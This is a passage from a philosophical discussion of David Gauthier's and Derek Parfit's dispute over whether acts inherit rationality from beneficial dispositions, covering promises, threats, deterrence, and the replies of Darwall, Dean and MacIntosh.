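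*Assure and Threaten* suggests an answer. Gauthier argues there that an act is rational because the agent benefits from *deliberating* in a way that supports it, not from *believing* it rational. He offers this as an account of what makes acts rational, so the demon who rewards beliefs is not a counterexample. But a critic could imagine another demon, who rewards people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Deliberating in this way would serve their aim best, so the acts they chose would be rational by Gauthier's definition. Gauthier could reply that a way of deliberating should get credit only for the acts it leads to and the options it opens, not for rewards that someone attaches to it directly. That restriction would need a defence, since he argued that we should judge ways of deliberating by their effects because every effect on the agent's life matters.

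### The drugged father again

Schelling's robbery raises a similar problem for the theory. According to Parfit, Gauthier first responded that the father's crazy acts are good for him because they persuade the robber that threats are useless. The acts would then be rational on any theory, so the case would not be one of rational irrationality.

Parfit changes the case to remove this benefit. The robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does, so he is convinced before the father does anything. The father then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts have only bad effects. But as long as the harm they do is smaller than the benefit of being in the drugged state, that state is still the best one for him to be in, and Gauthier's theory implies that the acts are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.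 Even Hume, who thought that reason could not criticize our ultimate aims, required a rational agent to be *trying* to achieve them. On Gauthier's view, a man could act rationally while trying to frustrate his aims, or even while doing something because he believed it was irrational.

Gauthier's later article would have given him a way to avoid this result. If an act is rational only when a rational way of deliberating supports it, then burning a manuscript in order to preserve it might not be rational. This wouldn't help him with the case of the man who keeps the coconut, because that man does deliberate.

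In the chapter, Gauthier defended himself differently, saying that our intuitions about the father don't matter because "rationality" is a technical term both in Parfit's book and in his own reply. Parfit denies this, saying he was asking what it is rational to want and do in the ordinary sense. He adds that Gauthier also used the robbery to argue that our ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken, and nobody can correct an ordinary idea by giving the word a new meaning. If Gauthier had merely stipulated that acts are "rational" when they come from useful dispositions, his conclusion would be trivial. Darwall had made a similar point in 1986, saying that we could agree to use the word in Gauthier's way and then ask whether we really should perform the "rational" act.

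### Intending to retaliate

The same disagreement came up over nuclear weapons. Gauthier had argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate if attacked, because the intention might prevent the attack, and that retaliating would be rational if deterrence failed. David Lewis replied in *The Security Gamble* (1984), a collection on deterrence, that the intention could be rational but the retaliation would not be. Gauthier answered in the same volume that people who accept a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions they require", as Parfit quotes him. Calling an act irrational means saying that it should not be performed, and Gauthier thought nobody could say this about an act while endorsing the policy it was part of.

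Parfit thinks the mistake is in the word "require". If a deterrent policy works, nobody retaliates, so the retaliation cannot be necessary to its success. Promises are different because a trustworthy person must expect to keep them. Even so, he gets into agreements because of his disposition, not because he later keeps his promises. If keeping a particular promise were necessary for the benefit, keeping it wouldn't be worse for him. Parfit therefore describes the acts that are worse for the agent as unwelcome side effects of a good policy. We can say that they "should" happen, in the sense that things should be such that they happen, and still call them irrational.

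This works well for the father, whose burnt manuscripts really are incidental to his safety. It is less convincing for the farmer. He cannot give a sincere assurance and regard the helping as something that will merely happen to him, like a headache that comes with a medicine. He has to plan to help. As Gauthier puts it, giving the assurance and then breaking it is not a course of action that anyone can choose as a whole. Lewis and Parfit can accept this, since it concerns what the farmer must intend in order to get his neighbour's help. They would still say that the plan did its work when the neighbour arrived. (By 1994, Gauthier had given up part of his defence of deterrence, for reasons that have to do with threats that fail.)

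### Do acts inherit their rationality?

Darwall traces the dispute to the two philosophers' different starting points, which he compares to a difference between moral theories. Some moral theories start from good outcomes and use them to assess both acts and character. Because acts and character are assessed separately, a good person won't necessarily always do the right act. Other theories, such as Kant's on Darwall's reading, start from an ideal of the good person and use it to work out which acts are right. Parfit's defence of S is of the first kind. Gauthier seems to belong with Kant, because he thinks there is no fact about whether an act is rational apart from what a fully rational person would be disposed to choose. Darwall calls Gauthier's version of the carry-over claim, which is limited to fully rational people, the Inheritance Principle.

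But Gauthier defines the rational person by results, whereas Kant didn't define the good person that way. Darwall thinks the two parts of Gauthier's view are in tension. If a person is rational because his dispositions serve his aim, why isn't an act rational because it serves his aim? Consequentialists face the same question if they judge rules by their results and acts only by the rules. Darwall suggests that anyone attracted to the Inheritance Principle should stop defining the rational person by results, and ask which principles rational people would choose for everyone from an impartial standpoint. Gauthier could hardly follow this advice, because he wanted to derive the constraints of morality from each person's own concerns without first assuming impartiality.

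Dean tries to defend Gauthier without relying on the idea of inheritance. He distinguishes the aim of a theory of rationality from the policy it gives people for pursuing that aim. The right policy is the one that best satisfies the aim, and acting rationally consists in following it, so an act doesn't have to inherit its rationality from a disposition. Parfit also divides S into parts, but Dean says Parfit overlooks the possibility of accepting S1, about the aim, while rejecting S3, about acts. Dean isn't sure whether his argument is new or a charitable reading of the one in *Morals by Agreement*.

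He also insists that a rational disposition is not the same as a rationally chosen one. Gauthier officially measures benefit by a person's present preferences, and someone may not now care how well his whole life goes. In that case, the ordinary theory might not advise him to become a constrained maximizer, even if that disposition would serve him best over his lifetime. Dean therefore thinks Gauthier should rest his case on what it is like to have the disposition, and leave aside whether anyone would choose it.

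Dean's version removes a doubtful inference, but someone who accepts the aim can still ask, as Darwall does, why we should use it to judge policies rather than single acts. Dean offers two considerations. First, the hard cases for constrained maximization arise only when someone has misjudged another person, as the master did when he forgot that his former slave now ignored threats. By contrast, the ordinary theory leaves people harvesting alone even when everyone knows exactly what everyone else will do. Dean grants that the importance of this difference depends on whether we should test a theory on ideal agents or real ones. Second, if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, he thinks it would be perverse to say that it becomes the wrong policy merely because the situation arises.

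## Whether to act on a disposition that has turned out badly

Dean was defending policies that are still the best ones when the time comes to follow them. But a disposition can also turn out to have been a mistake. The man with the coconut reasonably expected that ignoring threats would free him, and now it is about to kill him. In his chapter in *Reading Parfit*, Gauthier distinguishes three levels of commitment that someone might have to a disposition. Parfit restates them as claims about when it is rational to act on one:

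- A: It is rational if the person acquired the disposition because he reasonably believed that this would make his life go better.
- B: It is rational if he has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make his life go better.
- C: It is rational if he has reason to believe that having the disposition is making his life go better now.

Gauthier's wording of B is that the person reasonably expects "past and prospective adherence to the disposition to be maximally beneficial". Parfit takes this to mean a single judgment about the person's whole life, past and future. It could also be read as requiring both that the disposition has been good for him and that it will be, but Parfit points out that B would then be no different from C.

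### Two changes to the island case

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier held A. He accepted that the man should keep the coconut and die, and wrote of Parfit's example, "We are unmoved". By the time of the chapter he had moved to B, which doesn't require anyone to stick to a disposition that he knows has failed to make his life go better. Once the master has made his threat, the former slave no longer has reason to think that becoming a threat-ignorer was good for him, so B doesn't imply that he should refuse. Parfit grants that this retreat hardly damages Gauthier's defence of morality, because most of the moral constraints Gauthier cares about are good for people on the whole and so meet B's condition too.

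Parfit then changes the story. Suppose that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so that if he hands over the coconut he will soon be free. (The rescuers remove any doubt about whether the life he would save is worth living.)

An example with invented numbers, which are not Parfit's, shows how the three claims differ. All years are counted from the day the man changed his disposition. Without the change, he would have died after 5 years. Fifteen years have now passed, so he gets 15 years if he ignores the threat and 40 if he gives in. A implies that it is rational to refuse, because the change was a reasonable one to make. B implies the same, because 15 years are better than 5. C does not, because having the disposition now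 shortens his life by 25 years.

One could object that the man should have acquired a less crude disposition, to ignore threats except when this would be disastrous. But Gauthier says that any such qualification might have made the disposition less valuable at the time, and Parfit adds that in this case it would have. Parfit also notes that if we allow exceptions here, we should allow them for trustworthiness too, which Gauthier can't accept.

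Parfit's main argument against B is that the man should now try to lose his disposition, and if it is irrational to keep a disposition, there seems to be no reason why it must be rational to act on it. Parfit tries to show that Gauthier has to agree that the man should try to lose the disposition. It would be good for the man to have a higher-order disposition to drop his other dispositions whenever they become disastrous, so by Gauthier's theory it would be rational to act on that higher-order disposition.

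That last step is doubtful. The man is transparent, so a master who saw the higher-order disposition would know that a terrible enough threat would work. Ignoring threats until they become disastrous, and then dropping the habit, is much the same as the qualified disposition, which Parfit has just assumed to be worse. Gauthier could therefore deny that the higher-order disposition is a good one to have. Parfit would be left with the intuition that a man with rescuers on the beach has no reason to die for a habit just because it saved him once. That intuition is strong, but it doesn't follow from Gauthier's premises.

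### What it would cost to retreat to C

Gauthier could avoid the problem by adopting C. Parfit thinks Gauthier already seems to rely on it when he discusses the drugged father. Madness is the best state for the father only until the police arrive. If he had to choose one disposition for the rest of his life, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold.

But if temporary dispositions count, the case for keeping promises is weaker. Trustworthiness is good for Gauthier's farmer while he is asking his neighbour for help. Once his crops are in and he is about to leave for Florida, he would do better to lose it, if only for long enough to break his word. C then seems to imply that breaking his word is rational. A person who is negotiating one agreement while keeping another may still need to be trustworthy. But Parfit thinks we could break some other promises quickly and secretly, to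 our own advantage. If Gauthier denied that we can ever count on secrecy, he would be returning to the old claim that honesty is always in our interest.

B supports keeping the farmer's promise but also implies that the islander should die. C does not require the islander to die, but it also releases the farmer from his promise. Gauthier needs a principle that requires the farmer to keep his promise without requiring the islander to die.

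### Foolish commitments

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier looks for such a principle by asking which commitments it is rational to honour. The first idea he considers, that a person should choose only among acts he could have intended when he committed himself, is too strict. Suppose someone sincerely promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to his future. If missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the acquaintance, it is surely rational to break the promise.

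Gauthier also rejects the view that people should honour only the commitments that it was rational to make. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when he should have known that the owner would take $50. His offer was irrational, so by this rule he could take the object and not pay. But nobody who knew that he reasoned this way would sell him anything, since he might always decide afterwards that he had offered too much.

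Gauthier settles on a test in which the person, when the time comes to act, compares how his life will go if he does the best thing his commitment allows with how it would have gone if he had never committed himself. If honouring the commitment leaves him at least as well off, he should honour it. If it leaves him worse off, the commitment was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him, which might still be to honour it for the sake of his reputation. The promise to meet the acquaintance fails this test, but the buyer's offer passes as long as the object is worth $100 to him, because overpaying is still better than going without.

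The farmer also passes the test. He loses something by returning the help, but he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. The test is close to B, but it applies to particular commitments instead of whole dispositions.

### Why threats fail the test

Gauthier illustrates threats with a second pair of farmers, who share a lane to the public road. The one whose farm lies further along decides to stop helping with the shared part, because he knows the other needs the lane and will look after it anyway. The other farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he is worse off than if he had made no threat, because he would then have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to having no decent lane. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational by the test.

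The same is true of threats in general. When an assurance works, the other person helps, so the one who gave it has already benefited when he takes on the burden of keeping it. A threat has to be carried out only if it has failed, and doing so leaves the person who made it worse off without having gained anything. Since a rational person can't sincerely intend to do what she expects to be irrational, Gauthier concludes that she can give assurances but apparently can't make threats.

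Gauthier admits that this is embarrassing, because he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once. On his earlier view, someone whose threat has failed should carry it out if she had good reasons for making it. He changed his mind because she learns something new from the failure. She made the threat because she thought it was her best option, and she now knows that it wasn't. The farmer usually learns nothing of this kind when his neighbour's harvest comes, because his assurance has worked as he hoped.

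The test makes promises binding and pointless revenge irrational, which suits Gauthier, but it also rules out some useful assurances. In Gauthier's example, if the neighbour doesn't help, he gets a payoff of 9 and the farmer gets 5. If they help each other, the neighbour gets 10, while the farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. If the neighbour helps and the farmer doesn't, the farmer gets 10 and the neighbour gets nothing.

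An unconditional assurance would be good for both of them. The farmer could expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5, and the neighbour would get 10, which is more than 9. But if the farmer is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0, and he would have had 5 if he had promised nothing, so by the test he shouldn't return it. He knows this in advance, so he can sincerely promise only to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the neighbour, who would rather keep his 9. They harvest alone, and the farmer's own rationality has again kept him from an agreement he wanted, which was Gauthier's complaint against S.

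### Policies

Gauthier answers by applying the test to policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. On a particular occasion, retaliating may lose it money, even after counting the effects on its reputation. But if the policy as a whole has left the firm better off than it would have been without the policy, it is rational to retaliate.

This helps with risky assurances too. With the payoffs above, a farmer who made ten such agreements would on average gain 3 in eight and lose 5 in two, for a total gain of 14. After an unlucky harvest, he could still say that he was better off for being someone who makes and keeps these agreements. He may not be able to say this if he made only one agreement, just before retiring to Florida.

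Some threats can also be rational as part of a policy, though Gauthier suspects that they have a place only in dealings with people who are less than fully rational. This doesn't extend to what he calls *apocalyptic* threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Such a threat might be so unlikely to fail that making it offers the best prospects, but if it did fail, the person would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy had gained or could be expected to gain. Carrying it out would then be irrational, so a rational person can't sincerely make it.

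Gauthier sees that this leaves him with a smaller version of the problem he started with. A rational person cannot make an apocalyptic threat, even when making it could save her. If he returned to his earlier view, she could make the threat, but if it failed she would have reason to carry it out, with disastrous results. He concludes that no account of rational deliberation can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time. In a footnote he suggests that perhaps he should claim only to have *minimized* the self-defeat. This is a significant concession, because he had said that it is surely a mistake to accept a self-defeating account of deliberation when another is available, and now the accounts seem to differ in how often they are self-defeating.

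Neither philosopher applied the policy test to the amended island case, but it seems to give the same answer as B. Ignoring threats is a policy, and it protected the man only because he sincerely intended to follow it. If he follows it now, he gets 15 years, compared with the 5 he would have had without it. By this test, he should keep the coconut and die. The exclusion of apocalyptic threats doesn't apply, because it covers only disasters that wipe out everything the policy has gained, and he is still ten years ahead.

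Gauthier has two possible replies. He allows that people may reasonably change their minds when their situation turns out very different from what they expected, and the man may not have expected to be rescued. But we can suppose that the man did consider rescue when he changed his disposition, and judged that making an exception for it would weaken his protection. The other reply is to compare the man's policy with the best one he could have had, instead of with none. But the buyer would use the same comparison to excuse himself from paying his $100.

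The islander has his ten extra years whatever he does about the coconut, just as the farmer has his harvest whether or not he returns the help. If a past gain can make it rational for the farmer to do what is now worse for him, it is hard to see why it can't do the same for the islander. Parfit says that talk of commitment has some appeal with promises but makes little sense with threats. That seems right, but Gauthier's test gives no reason for the difference, because it depends only on what the agent himself has gained.

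### MacIntosh's alternative

Duncan MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier's theories require even the farmer to help. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), he argues that once a cooperative disposition has persuaded the other side to cooperate, it is best to drop it. If acts are rational when they come from the disposition that it is now best to have, it is then rational to cheat. This resembles Parfit's objection to C, but MacIntosh later argued that this *reversion problem*, as he calls it, defeats both the theory Gauthier held in the 1980s and the one in *Assure and Threaten*. The farmer still wants what he wanted before, and the intention to help no longer serves those wants.

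Gauthier suggested in correspondence that people would see through commitments that lapse in this way, so a person who made them wouldn't be deliberating in the way best for her. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier has not described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem. This objection seems too hasty when applied to Gauthier's 1994 theory. The theory's test limits the farmer to acts compatible with his assurance unless the assurance has proved foolish, so he can't simply choose a new intention as if he had never formed the first. MacIntosh can still ask why someone whose aim is unchanged should accept that limit.

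MacIntosh also thinks that Gauthier was wrong to give up threats. Consider a leader who wants as little harm as possible and could probably prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. Gauthier's 1994 theory implies that she can't rationally form this intention. MacIntosh objects that this saves her from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a certain one. He adds that the theory has conflicting implications if she could have someone brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. She should do so because it would probably prevent the attack, but she should not because it would give her an irrational intention. Parfit would see no conflict, since he thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. MacIntosh's charge works only against someone who, like Gauthier, wants to avoid saying that.

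MacIntosh proposes that a rational person in this position changes what she wants. The leader goes from wanting the least possible harm to wanting the least possible harm except in retaliation against someone she had to threaten. Her old preferences favour the change because it will probably prevent the attack. If the attack comes anyway, her new preferences favour retaliating and give her no reason to change back. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person would need no hypnotist for this, because her preferences would adjust by themselves, as her beliefs do when she gets new evidence.

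This suits Gauthier's official measure of benefit, a person's present preferences, better than it suits S. If happiness is what is good for the leader, wanting to retaliate doesn't make retaliating good for her, just as Kate's passion doesn't make overworking good for Kate. An editor of the journal *Ethics* raised a similar worry with MacIntosh, who replied that no fixed standard of how well a life goes could coherently guide someone through such cases. MacIntosh's theory also seems to imply that if the islander has come to care more about ignoring threats than about living, it is rational for him to die over the coconut.

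Gauthier eventually gave up constrained maximization. Gauthier (2013), in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, argues that rational people cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. They don't each look for the best reply to what the others do, so Andy and Betty should both keep silent. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, Hurley reports that Gauthier also came to treat a person's own benefit as only one source of reasons among several. A true friend acts for reasons of friendship, and people who act only for their own benefit miss what friendship has to offer. Gauthier thought the same was true of morality. On this view, the farmer's promise can give him a reason to help that need not come from his own aim.
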